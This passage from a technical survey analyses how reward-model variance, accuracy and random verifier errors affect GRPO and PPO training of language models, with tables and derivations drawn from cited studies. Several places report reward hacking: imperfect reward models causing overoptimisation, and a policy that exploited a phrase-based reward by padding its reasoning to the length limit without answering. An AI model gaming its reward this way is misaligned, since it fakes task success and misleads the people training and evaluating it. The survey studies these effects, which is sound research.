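| True reward (ArmoRM) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Before measuring variance, the researchers rescaled each reward model's scores to have a total variance of 1 over 500 prompts with ten answers each. The variance column therefore gives the share of the total that comes from differences between answers to the same prompt. For ArmoRM this share is only about a quarter. The rest comes from differences between prompts, which RLOO subtracts out.

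The accurate low-variance model raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate ones. During the first couple of epochs, training on an imperfect reward model even increased the true reward more than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, however, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect models and in some cases fell because of reward hacking, as in the overoptimisation curves of Gao and colleagues. Accurate reward models also reached a given true reward with less KL divergence. In this experiment, variance mattered most for early speed, while accuracy had more effect on the final policy.

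The next table shows how well each measure predicted the gain after one epoch, which in this software covers half of the prompts.

| Measure before training | Correlation with gain in training reward | Correlation with gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.982 | 0.834 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own answers | −0.762 | −0.283 |
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | −0.933 | −0.507 |
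| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.676 | 0.940 |

These correlations come from six reward models, and the negative values for accuracy are due in large part to the artificial one, which has perfect accuracy and the lowest variance. Among the five ordinary models, variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers have a correlation of 0.999, so comparing those five can't show which of the two made the difference. The figure of 0.982 also partly reflects the scale of the scores, because the same change in the policy raises a reward model's own score more when its scores are widely spaced.

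The artificial model is also an unusual test case, because training on it is a bit like training on half of the prompts. Its average variance is a little under half of ArmoRM's, as expected if half of the prompts supply almost no signal and the rest are nearly unchanged. However, Razin and colleagues report similar trends with other shares of prompts and other shrinking factors.

Four more sets of runs used a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters and varied the initial fine-tuning, the true reward or the rescaling. Variance still predicted the gain in training reward, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.94, but its correlation with the gain in true reward was only 0.26 to 0.41. The average of variance and accuracy had a correlation with the gain in true reward of 0.73 to 0.89 in three of the sets and 0.29 in the other. In that set, the five ordinary reward models had similar variances, from 0.685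 to 0.755, although their accuracy on the policy's own answers ranged from 57% to 70%. But all five had more than twice the variance of the true reward, and their early lead over it was even larger than in the main experiment. Variance seems to help detect large differences between scorers but to be of little use for small ones.

In the main experiment, the reward model trained only on UltraFeedback's answers was the most accurate of the five on those answers but the least accurate on the policy's own answers. Razin and colleagues found that reward models with this pattern of accuracy trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking.

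### Four public reward models

A separate experiment trained six starting policies for one pass over the prompts, using reward models that other developers had released. The table shows the gain in true reward, with columns ordered by the reward models' RewardBench scores (90.9, 88.4, 74.5 and 65.4, from left to right).

| Starting policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
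|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

The best reward model changes with the policy, as the theorem allows, but not very often. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score performed best for four of the six policies, and in one of those four its lead was within the variation between runs.

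RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and reward model scores rose more when policies trained on it than on any other reward model. But it was also the least accurate on the policy's own answers, ranking only 64% to 68% correctly, against at least 70% for the others, and it never produced the largest gain in true reward.

### Does GRPO cancel the problem?

GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which ought to help a narrow scorer. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) proves that multiplying all of a group's scores by the same positive number leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged, apart from the effect of the small constant in the denominator. In the four-answer example, both scorers give advantages of +1.37, +0.34, −0.34 and −1.37. The advantages no longer shrink with the scores, so the KL penalty doesn't become relatively stronger.

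The objection is right for uniform shrinking. Razin and colleagues' accurate low-variance model shrinks all the scores for a prompt by the same factor, so GRPO should remove most of its disadvantage. But they ran GRPO only with the four public reward models, not with this one. Those runs used three policies with about 1 billion parameters and two answers per prompt. With two answers, GRPO gives the higher-scoring one a fixed positive advantage and the other the negative of it, whether the scores differ by 0.001 or by 0.9. The advantages depend only on which answer scores higher, so these runs can't really test whether the spread of scores matters.

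The results fit that reading. For Pythia-1B, the reward model with the lowest variance gave the largest gain in true reward, 0.131 compared with 0.067 to 0.101 for the others. For the other two policies, the four reward models produced similar gains, 0.274 to 0.290 for one policy and 0.139 to 0.159 for the other.

Shrinking all rewards uniformly may matter less than the theory suggests, even without GRPO. Razin and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, which divides each parameter's update by the size of its recent gradients. This largely cancels the effect of multiplying all rewards by a constant, except that the rewards' weight relative to the KL penalty still changes. In preliminary runs, such scaling didn't change the trends they observed.

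But dividing by the standard deviation doesn't solve every problem with a low-variance reward model, and it can make noise a bigger problem. Every reward model's scores contain some noise. When the real differences between answers are tiny, the noise may be just as large, and GRPO magnifies both. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* gives the extreme case, in which an answer that scores slightly above seven equal ones gets the same advantage as a single success among seven failures.

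*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested this with a preference reward model. Removing the division improved the quality and diversity of the answers, but made little difference with sparse, noise-free rewards. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) also found faster improvement and a higher peak without the division. It gives the example that GRPO treats a group with scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 the same as a group with scores of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55.

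Uneven spacing between scores is another problem. Suppose a scorer gives the four answers 0.90, 0.89, 0.88 and 0.10. Its ranking is perfect and its variance is 0.117, higher than the wide scorer's. GRPO's advantages are +0.61, +0.58, +0.55 and −1.73, so the policy quickly learns to avoid D but gets almost no push from C towards A. Variance measures the total spread, and here nearly all of it comes from D.

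### Right-or-wrong rewards

If a verifier accepts a rollout with probability $p$, the average reward is $p$. The average squared reward is also $p$, since squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing, so the variance is $p-p^2=p(1-p)$. A group of eight rollouts produces an update only if the verifier accepts some and rejects others, which happens with probability $1-p^8-(1-p)^8$.

| Acceptance rate $p$ | Reward variance | Chance that a group of eight is mixed |
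|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 8% |
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 99% |

With a perfect verifier, $p$ is the policy's success rate, so the reward variance is low on very hard and very easy prompts. A better verifier couldn't raise it, but more rollouts per prompt can help. At $p=0.01$, a group of 64 rollouts contains both correct and incorrect answers 47% of the time.

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, derived how the size of the update depends on the split. If the verifier accepts $k$ of $G$ rollouts, GRPO's update for the prompt is

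$$g=\sigma\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-),\qquad \sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

where $\bar s_+$ and $\bar s_-$ are the average gradients of the log-probability for accepted and rejected rollouts. Without the division, $\sigma^2$ takes the place of $\sigma$. So dividing by the standard deviation weakens the effect of the spread but doesn't remove it. An even split among eight rollouts has a multiplier 1.5 times that of a one-to-seven split with the division, and 2.3 times without it. Using recorded solve rates for 215,608 problems in the Big-Math dataset, Bay and Yearick calculated that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous and produce no update at all.

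A bad verifier can produce higher reward variance than a good one. Suppose the policy solves 1% of its problems and the verifier accepts every right answer and 10% of wrong ones. The verifier then accepts 10.9% of all rollouts, which makes the reward variance about ten times as high as with a perfect verifier. 60% of groups are mixed, but 91% of the rewards go to wrong answers.

### Raising the variance on purpose

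Yang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RLHF Training with Reward Variance Increase*, turned Razin and colleagues' theory into a training method called GRPOVI. It replaces the scores $r_i$ in each group with new scores $z_i$ that solve

$$\max_z \sum_i p_i z_i^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i p_i z_i=\sum_i p_i r_i,\quad m\le z_i\le M$$

while never reversing the order of two answers. The weights $p_i$ are the starting model's probabilities for the answers, rescaled to sum to 1, and $m$ and $M$ are the lowest and highest scores allowed. Since the average can't change, maximising the sum of squares maximises the variance. The solution has at most three different values: the top answers get $M$, the bottom ones get $m$, and any in between share a single score. Finding it takes very little computing time.

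Yang and colleagues trained a Pythia model on UltraFeedback prompts with eight answers per group, using two of the public reward models above for training and ArmoRM as the true reward. They repeated each run four times. GRPOVI reached a higher true reward than ordinary GRPO after the same number of steps, on both training and test prompts, though they plot the gains without quantifying the speed-up. Training lasted for one pass over the prompts, so the result is about learning speed and doesn't establish the highest reward either method could reach with longer training.

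Their explanation is open to doubt. In the four-answer example, with equal weights and allowed scores from 0 to 1, GRPOVI turns the narrow scores into 1, 1, 0 and 0. The variance rises to 0.25, but GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Their overall size is the same as before, but B now gets as much credit as A, and C as much blame as D. If this helps, it may be because coarse scores hide noisy differences between similar answers, or because middling answers get more weight. Yang and colleagues didn't compare GRPOVI with a version of GRPO that omits the division, which would have helped to separate these effects.

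Other methods leave the scores unchanged and choose prompts whose rewards have high variance. *MMR1* (2025), which trains models to reason about images and text, justifies this with a theorem that, under a basic policy gradient algorithm, the expected improvement on a prompt is at least proportional to its reward variance. This complements Razin and colleagues' theorem. The way a scorer combines its criteria also affects the variance. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out that averaging several imperfectly correlated criteria into one score reduces the variance. The average of four uncorrelated criteria with equal variance has a quarter of the variance of each. Some of the lost variance is noise, however, so losing it isn't always harmful.

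Artificially creating reward variance in groups that have none doesn't seem to work. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) adds artificial answers with a reward of zero to groups in which all the answers are right. Adding eight of them to a group of eight raises each real answer's advantage from 0 to 0.97, and adding more raises it further, but the larger advantages didn't improve performance. That makes sense, because the real answers all get the same advantage, so the policy doesn't learn which of them is better.

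### Lower variance, faster training

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, a 2026 paper from the same research group, presents the most direct challenge to variance as a predictor. It describes a case in which the scorer with the lower starting variance trains the policy faster. Suppose the best answer has a true reward of 1 but is very rare, a mediocre answer has 0.8 and is common, and all others have −1. A policy trained on the true reward first moves toward the mediocre answer because it is common. Once the policy produces almost nothing else, the reward variance collapses and learning stalls. A scorer that wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 has lower variance at the start, but a policy trained on it moves directly to the best answer.

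In the tabular-like setting of the proof, training on the true reward takes at least on the order of $\pi_0(y^*)^{-14/13}$, while training with the error takes at most on the order of $\pi_0(y^*)^{-1}$, where $\pi_0(y^*)$ is the initial probability of the best answer. These exponents are close, so ignoring constants, the guaranteed slowdown is only about threefold even if the best answer has an initial probability of one in a million. The actual slowdown could be larger.

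The effect also appeared in a language model. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to satisfy two formatting constraints at once. One reward gave 0.5 for each constraint, and the other gave 1 for satisfying both and 0 otherwise. When one constraint was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the policy to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward led it to learn both. Yet partial credit can easily have the higher reward variance. If the policy meets the constraints independently 50% and 2% of the time, the variance is 0.067 with partial credit and 0.0099 with the all-or-nothing reward. In other cases partial credit worked as well or better, so the result depends on the policy and the task. Still, choosing a reward for its high initial variance can mean choosing one that leaves the policy stuck at a lower level.

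The same paper tested on a larger scale how well accuracy predicts the gain in true reward, using 13 reward models and four language models. It also tried a modified accuracy that ignores a wrong ranking when the worse answers score below the policy's current average, since such answers lose probability anyway. The modified measure usually did better, but every correlation with the gain was below 0.4, and some were negative. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicted the gain markedly worse than accuracy on examples from the policy's own training prompts.

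Accuracy can still predict training results well when it is measured on a suitable test. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) reports GRPO runs with 17 reward models. Accuracy on CARE, a test of cultural awareness, explained more than 60% of the variation in the results, while accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10%. Lai and colleagues found a similar contrast among reasoning reward models. The models' accuracy on one benchmark ranged only from 73% to 76% and had a correlation of 0.37 with the trained policies' performance, but a score that also required sound reasons had a correlation of 0.95.

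## Randomly flipped verdicts and the claim that noise changes only speed

Researchers can vary a verifier's errors cleanly by taking an exact checker and reversing some of its verdicts at random, at rates they set in advance. They can't do this with a preference reward model, because they don't choose which answers it misjudges. In *Rate or Fate?* (ICML 2026), Rad and colleagues ask whether this noise changes only the rate of learning or also its "fate", the policy's final accuracy. They conclude that noise mainly slows learning as long as the verifier is better than chance. They base this on an equation for a single prompt, which they then tested on programming problems.

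### From two error rates to one equation

Let $p$ be the share of the policy's answers to a prompt that are wrong, and let FP and FN be the verifier's false positive and false negative rates. A right answer earns a reward with probability $1-\mathrm{FN}$ and a wrong one with probability FP. The difference between these is Youden's index, $J=1-\mathrm{FP}-\mathrm{FN}$. The average reward over all answers is

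$$q=(1-p)(1-\mathrm{FN})+p\,\mathrm{FP}=(1-\mathrm{FN})-Jp$$

Every reward is 0 or 1, so the standard deviation is $\sigma=\sqrt{q(1-q)}$.

GRPO subtracts the average from each reward. A right answer earns $1-\mathrm{FN}$ on average, which is $Jp$ above $q$. A wrong answer earns FP, which is $J(1-p)$ below $q$. After division by the standard deviation, the expected advantages are

$$\mathbb{E}[A\mid\text{right}]=\frac{Jp}{\sigma},\qquad \mathbb{E}[A\mid\text{wrong}]=-\frac{J(1-p)}{\sigma}$$

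and the gap between them is $J/\sigma$.

The next step turns this gap into a speed. Suppose a single adjustable number $z$ controls the policy, with $p=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Raising $z$ slightly increases the log-probability of a wrong answer at the rate $1-p$ and reduces that of a right answer at the rate $p$. Weighting these by the advantages and by how often each kind of answer occurs gives an average push on $z$ of $-p(1-p)J/\sigma$. A small change in $z$ in turn changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much. Multiplying the two, with step size $\eta$ and time $t$ in training steps, gives the learning equation:

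$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\,\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

Suppose the policy answers a prompt correctly half of the time, and the verifier has a 10% false positive rate and a 20% false negative rate. Then $J=0.7$, the verifier accepts 45% of answers, and $\sigma=0.497$, so the advantage gap is $0.7/0.497=1.41$. With a perfect verifier, $\sigma=0.5$ and the gap is 2, so training with the noisy verifier is about 70% as fast.

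Prompt difficulty affects learning speed even without noise. With a perfect verifier, the right-hand side becomes $-\eta\,[p(1-p)]^{3/2}$, which is largest in magnitude at $p=0.5$. Compared with that peak, learning is 4.6 times slower on a prompt that the policy solves 10% of the time, and 127 times slower at 1%.

### Above, at and below zero

Everything in the learning equation except $J$ is positive when $p$ is between 0 and 1, so the sign of $J$ alone sets the direction:

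- **$J>0$:** the share of wrong answers falls towards zero, whatever the error rates.
- **$J=0$:** the average change is zero. Real training samples only a few answers per prompt, so the policy still wanders at random.
- **$J<0$:** the share of wrong answers grows until it reaches one.

A policy can usually solve a problem, or fail to, in several ways. Rad and colleagues group answers into these "reasoning modes" and find that the direction of learning still depends only on $J$. Among the correct modes, the one most common at the start gradually displaces the others. The equations for this competition contain the same factor $J/\sigma$ as the equation for $p$, so dividing one by the other cancels it. In the theory, a noisy verifier with positive $J$ therefore takes the policy on a single prompt through the same sequence of answer distributions as a perfect one, only more slowly.

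### Why false positives and false negatives differ at the same $J$

Rad and colleagues give the rule of thumb that $J=0.5$ requires about twice as many steps. The paper inverts the ratio of speeds, writing $1/J$ instead of $J$, but its example is correct. The rule works near $p=0.5$ with balanced errors. Otherwise, $\sigma$ also matters, and it depends on which kind of error the verifier makes.

Two verifiers with the same $J=0.3$ can produce different learning speeds on a hard prompt with $p=0.9$. The first has 60% false positives and 10% false negatives. It accepts 63% of the answers, so $\sigma=0.483$ and the advantage gap is 0.62. The second has 10% false positives and 60% false negatives. It accepts only 13%, so $\sigma=0.336$ and the gap is 0.89. Learning is 44% faster with the second verifier. Most answers to a hard prompt are wrong, so false positives have more chances to occur than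 false negatives and add more noise to the rewards.

The order reverses on an easy prompt, because most answers are right and false negatives have more chances to occur. The table shows learning speed as a fraction of the speed with a perfect verifier on the same prompt.

| Share of wrong answers | 60% false positives, 10% false negatives | 10% false positives, 60% false negatives |
|---|---|---|
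| 0.9 | 19% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 35% | 35% |
| 0.1 | 27% | 19% |

The same effect shapes the end of training. When hardly any wrong answers remain, a verifier with false negatives still rejects some right ones, so $\sigma$ settles at $\sqrt{\mathrm{FN}(1-\mathrm{FN})}$. Without false negatives, nearly every reward is 1 and $\sigma$ shrinks to about $\sqrt{Jp}$. Dividing by this small number enlarges the penalty on the few wrong answers that are left. Solving the learning equation for small $p$ in the two cases gives

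$$p\approx\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{FN}(1-\mathrm{FN})}}{\eta J}\cdot\frac1t\quad(\mathrm{FN}>0),\qquad p\approx\frac{4}{\eta^2J}\cdot\frac{1}{t^2}\quad(\mathrm{FN}=0)$$

Halving the remaining error takes twice as much total training in the first case and about 1.4 times as much in the second. With $J=0.7$, cutting the share of wrong answers from 10% to 1% takes 1.2 times as long as with a perfect verifier if all the verifier's errors are false positives, and 4.4 times as long if they are all false negatives.

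These differences come from dividing by the standard deviation. Dr. GRPO, which leaves out that step, has an advantage gap of exactly $J$ at every difficulty, so in expectation the two kinds of error slow learning equally.

Small groups also weaken the asymmetry. The derivation uses the standard deviation over all the policy's possible outputs, whereas GRPO estimates it from a few rollouts. Repeating the calculation for groups of eight gives a gap equal to $J$ times a positive number that depends only on the acceptance rate, so the sign of $J$ still determines the direction. But the second verifier's lead on the hard prompt shrinks from 44% to about 19%, and the delays in going from 10% to 1% wrong answers become factors of 1.4 and 1.9. No advantage in a group of eight can exceed 2.65, so the enlargement stops once wrong answers are rarer than about one per group. From then on, the error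 falls as $1/t$ with either kind of noise.

### The experiment on Python problems

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model, on 10,239 Python problems. Unit tests supplied the true verdicts, which they flipped independently at fixed rates. They used GRPO with eight rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty, and trained for two epochs, or 1,410 steps. The scores below are averages over five runs on 594 other problems, with unaltered verdicts. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of these problems.

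| $J$ | False positives | False negatives | Solved after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The sign of $J$ predicted the direction in every row, which is good evidence for the threshold at zero, but the collapse at $J=-0.1$ was larger than the equation suggests. On a prompt that the policy solves 13% of the time, the equation predicts a push in the wrong direction less than a tenth as strong as the clean push in the right direction. Yet the policy lost nearly all its accuracy in the time that the clean run needed to gain 8 points. Rad and colleagues suggest that a failing policy writes longer answers, which exceed the length limit and automatically get a reward of zero,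 adding more false negatives. Shared parameters may also contribute, because a single habit, such as writing code that doesn't run, makes answers wrong on every problem. Thousands of weak pushes can then add up, which an equation for one prompt doesn't capture.

The evidence for "rate, not fate" is much weaker than the evidence for the threshold. At $J=0.7$ the policy achieved 73% of the clean run's gain, and at $J=0.3$ it achieved 40% or 23%. Either slower learning or a ceiling that falls with $J$ would produce this pattern, and the runs don't show which occurred. In the theory, accuracy on the training prompts ends at 100%, but even the clean run solved only about a fifth of the validation problems by the time it stopped. Rad and colleagues acknowledge the uncertainty, writing that they "remain agnostic about the exact asymptotic behavior".

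At $J=0.3$, the policy scored 16.0% when all the verifier's errors were false negatives and 14.6% when they were all false positives, a difference of about eight of the 594 problems. Rad and colleagues say that this supports their result about the end of training, but that result implies the opposite, because the policy should learn faster late in training if the verifier makes no false negatives. The effect on hard prompts explains the difference better, because the policy was still failing most of its problems.

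*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) warns that swapping a verifier's two error rates also changes its overall accuracy unless half of the answers are right, which complicates the comparison between the two verifiers. For a policy that solves 13% of its problems, 70% false positives make 61% of all verdicts wrong, while 70% false negatives make only 9% wrong. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that false negatives did more damage on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The larger policy in that study solved well over half of the problems after training with clean rewards, and in that range the learning equation also makes false negatives more harmful. So neither experiment supports a general rule that one kind of error is worse.

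### From one prompt to a real training run

The equation uses a separate value of $J$ for each prompt, and the average over all prompts can be positive even when $J$ is negative on some of them. Suppose a verifier is perfect on 80% of prompts but has $J=-0.5$ on the other 20%, perhaps because the answer key is wrong there. Its average $J$ is 0.7. If the policy learned each prompt separately, its accuracy would approach 100% on the first group and 0% on the second, so it would end at 80% overall no matter how long it trained. Rad and colleagues' experiment avoided this by using the same error rates on every problem.

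Errors on different answers to the same prompt may also be related. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, examined 24,998 groups of eight answers to mathematics problems. Verifier errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53, so eight answers gave about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. The correlation was close to zero for answers with units and much higher for fractions and square roots, where the eight answers tend to share a form that the verifier handles badly. This doesn't necessarily contradict the theory because, as Xin points out, mixing prompts with high and low error rates produces such a correlation even if errors are independent within each prompt. Still, the correlation means that one pair of error rates describes a real verifier poorly, and that averaging over a group removes less noise than the group's size suggests.

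Natural errors also repeat. A weak test suite accepts the same faulty program every time, whereas a random flip accepts it only sometimes. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tracked such false positives while training three families of models on code, with test suites whose $J$ was well above zero. As the theory predicts, the wrongly accepted programs did not take over. But their share declined in only one family. In the other two it stayed flat, even in a continuation that ran twice as long. The share may be falling very slowly, or some of these programs may persist permanently. Gupta and Joshi say the largest gap in the field is the lack of a comparable theory for errors that depend on the answer and that a policy can learn to exploit.

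The claim that final accuracy will be equal also assumes unlimited training. The equation implies that, even with a perfect verifier, raising a prompt's solve rate from 1% to 10% takes longer than raising it from 10% to 90%. Any fixed training budget therefore leaves many hard prompts unfinished, and noise leaves more of them unfinished, so even noise that only slows learning lowers accuracy when training stops.

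Finally, the learning equation gives no change at all at $p=1$, for any $J$, so the policy must already produce some right answers.

### A KL penalty makes the end point depend on $J$

With a KL penalty, noisy verdicts lower final accuracy for the same reason narrowly spaced scores do. Both weaken the effect of the reward relative to the penalty, so the trained model stays closer to the starting model.

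The effect follows from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\lambda}$ and rescales. Under random errors, the average reward $r$ is $1-\mathrm{FN}$ for a right answer and FP for a wrong one. The odds of a right answer, meaning its probability divided by that of a wrong one, therefore end at

$$\text{final odds}=\text{starting odds}\times e^{J/\lambda}$$

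For a prompt that the starting model solves 10% of the time, the final accuracy is:

| Penalty $\lambda$ | $J=1$ | $J=0.7$ | $J=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94% | 79% | 33% |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 99% | 69% |
| 0.05 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 98% |

More training doesn't change any of these numbers. If $J$ is zero, the policy ends where it started, at 10%.

This formula omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) analysed GRPO with a KL penalty and no noise, and proved that training settles at an accuracy above the starting model's. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, extended the analysis to random errors, with $J/\sigma$ in place of $J$ in the exponent. They proved that, with the same penalty, noise strictly lowers the accuracy at which training settles, though it stays above the starting accuracy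 if $J$ is positive.

Rad and colleagues reach the same conclusion by adding a second term to their learning equation:

$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\,\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2-\beta\,p(1-p)\left[\log\frac{p}{1-p}-\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\right]$$

Here $p_0$ is the starting share of wrong answers and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The second term always pulls $p$ back towards $p_0$. When $J$ is positive, the policy settles above its starting accuracy, and its final accuracy is higher when $\beta$ is smaller. When $J$ is negative, the verifier is misleading and the policy settles below its starting accuracy, but the penalty prevents a complete collapse.

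The two analyses disagree about how much a weak penalty matters. In Rad and colleagues' equation, the effect of the rewards shrinks faster than the effect of the penalty as wrong answers become rare, so with $\beta=0.01\eta$ a low $J$ can cause a loss of a few percentage points. In El Mansouri and colleagues' formula, a coefficient of 0.01 leaves a difference far too small to measure, even at $J=0.3$. The results differ because El Mansouri and colleagues assume that each update fully solves the penalised problem, while Rad and colleagues follow small steps and use a different kind of gradient for the penalty than for the rewards. If El Mansouri and colleagues' formula is closer to the truth, random noise has almost no effect on the theoretical end point of recent large runs with penalties of 0.001 or zero, and any loss in those runs must come from limited training or from errors that aren't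 random.

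## What random errors cost at a fixed training budget

In runs of ordinary length, the accuracy lost to randomly injected errors varies widely between experiments. With $J=0.3$, El Mansouri and colleagues measured losses from 0.2 to 27 percentage points, depending on the policy, while another experiment measured a loss of only 4 points with $J=0.2$. The experiments differ in which verdicts they flip together, how often the policy trains on each problem and how capable the policy is at the start.

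### Flipping whole questions

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from a set of 57,000 mathematics problems, using PPO without a KL penalty. They reversed the verdicts on all four rollouts for a random share of the questions. Accuracy on MATH-500 started at about 5% and levelled off within 150 steps.

The clean run peaked at 75.85%, and the run with 40% of questions flipped peaked at 72.02%, even though its $J$ was only 0.2. Runs with fewer flips ended close to the clean result and learned about as fast. At 50%, where $J=0$, training collapsed. The smaller Qwen2.5-3B also tolerated 40% flips but learned noticeably more slowly. These figures are peaks, which fluctuate, and on two harder tests the run with 20% flips peaked above the clean one.

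Llama-3.1-8B did much worse than the Qwen models even without flips, and with 30% flips its MATH-500 accuracy fell to zero. $J$ was still 0.4, so the learning equation of Rad and colleagues predicts improvement. But that equation describes the average update, which is small when the policy rarely solves a problem. Suppose a policy solves 2% of its problems and the verifier flips 30% of questions. The average reward is 0.308, so a wrong answer scores 0.692 above average 30% of the time and 0.308 below it otherwise. On average it scores only 0.008 below, while the random variation is more than 50 times larger. Without a KL penalty, nothing pulls the policy back if it drifts.

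Lv and colleagues suspected that rewarding wrong answers does little harm because they often contain useful reasoning. To test this, they stopped checking answers and instead rewarded 40 phrases that were common in the outputs of a cleanly trained policy, such as "we know that". Each phrase added 0.025 to the reward, and repetition was penalized. Accuracy peaked at 70.21% and then declined. The policy had learned to hack the reward by revisiting its reasoning until it reached the length limit without giving a final answer.

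The tolerance of 40% flips looks less impressive next to the phrase reward, which produced about 65 points of the clean run's 71-point gain without any answer checking. Much of that early gain may come from the policy learning to finish its answers in the required format. The remaining 5.6 points are a better measure of what correct verdicts add, and the run with 40% flips got only 1.8 of them. This comparison is rough because it uses peak scores and the phrases came from a policy trained on correct verdicts.

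Lv and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on open-ended questions, using reward models with 85%, 75% and 65% accuracy. When GPT-4o compared the trained policies' answers, the policy trained with the 85% model had a net win rate of 4% against the 75% model's policy and 25% against the 65% model's. The variance of the reward models' scores also fell with accuracy, from 0.194 to 0.116 to 0.067, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of accuracy from that of variance. Adding a small phrase reward to low-scoring answers narrowed the 25% gap to 8%, although it slightly lowered the variance.

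### Flipping groups, rollouts or single tests

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye compared several patterns of random error. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three unit tests each, using GRPO with 16 rollouts per problem and no KL penalty. The reward was the share of tests that a program passed. In the main experiment, they randomly chose a share of the 16-rollout groups and reversed every test result in them, making a new random choice each time a problem came up.

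The table gives the average score under the real tests on 90 other problems, at two fixed points late in training. The untrained policy scored 0.487.

| Groups flipped | Runs | Score | Change in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 0.890 | | |
| 10% | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −3.0 to +1.8 |
| 20% | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 | −2.9 to +1.8 |
| 30% | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 | −4.2 to +0.2 |
| 40% | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 | −13.1 to −3.8 |
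| 50% | 4 | 0.355 | −53.5 | too scattered to be useful |

The measured loss stayed within 1 point at every error rate up to 20%, but the intervals include losses of about 3 points or more. They cover only variation between training runs, and a different set of 90 problems could shift the results further.

A short calculation explains why the policy can still learn. Flipping a whole group turns each reward $r_i$ into $1-r_i$ and the group's mean $m$ into $1-m$. The distance from the mean becomes

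$$(1-r_i)-(1-m)=-(r_i-m)$$

The standard deviation doesn't change, so every advantage $A$ becomes exactly $-A$. If this happens with probability $p$, the expected advantage is

$$(1-p)A+p(-A)=(1-2p)A$$

When 10% of rewards are flipped at random, an advantage of +1.29 becomes +1.03 on average. The average update shrinks but keeps its direction as long as the flip rate $p$ is below 50%.

Plesner and colleagues then compared four patterns at the same 10% rate. The table shows scores at the end of training. Most of the noisy settings had only one or two runs.

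| What flips together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| All results in a group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
| One test's results for all rollouts | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| One rollout's results on all tests | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Each result separately | 0.852 | 0.864 |

All four patterns give a program the same expected reward, but they affect comparisons within a group differently. Consider a simplified pass-or-fail version in which all 16 rollouts are correct. If all the rewards flip together, every reward becomes 0, so the advantages are all zero and the error does no harm. If each reward flips independently, there is an 81% chance that at least one correct answer is rejected. When exactly one is rejected, its advantage is −3.87, so the update strongly lowers the probability of a correct program.

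Separate flips also weaken the signal from real mistakes. If 15 rollouts are right and one is wrong, the clean advantages of right and wrong answers differ by 4.13. On average, group flips leave 80% of this gap, while separate flips leave 59% because correct answers marked wrong share the penalty. In an evenly split group, the two patterns shrink the gap about equally. Separate flips should therefore do the most damage late in training, when the policy solves most problems. The table is consistent with this explanation, but there are too few runs to confirm it.

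Lv and colleagues expected the opposite, that flipping the rewards of single answers would only slow learning, so they flipped whole questions instead. The difference may come from the algorithm. PPO compares each reward with a value network's prediction, so flipping the rewards for a question whose sampled answers are all correct pushes the policy away from those answers. The same flip has no effect in GRPO, which compares the answers only with each other.

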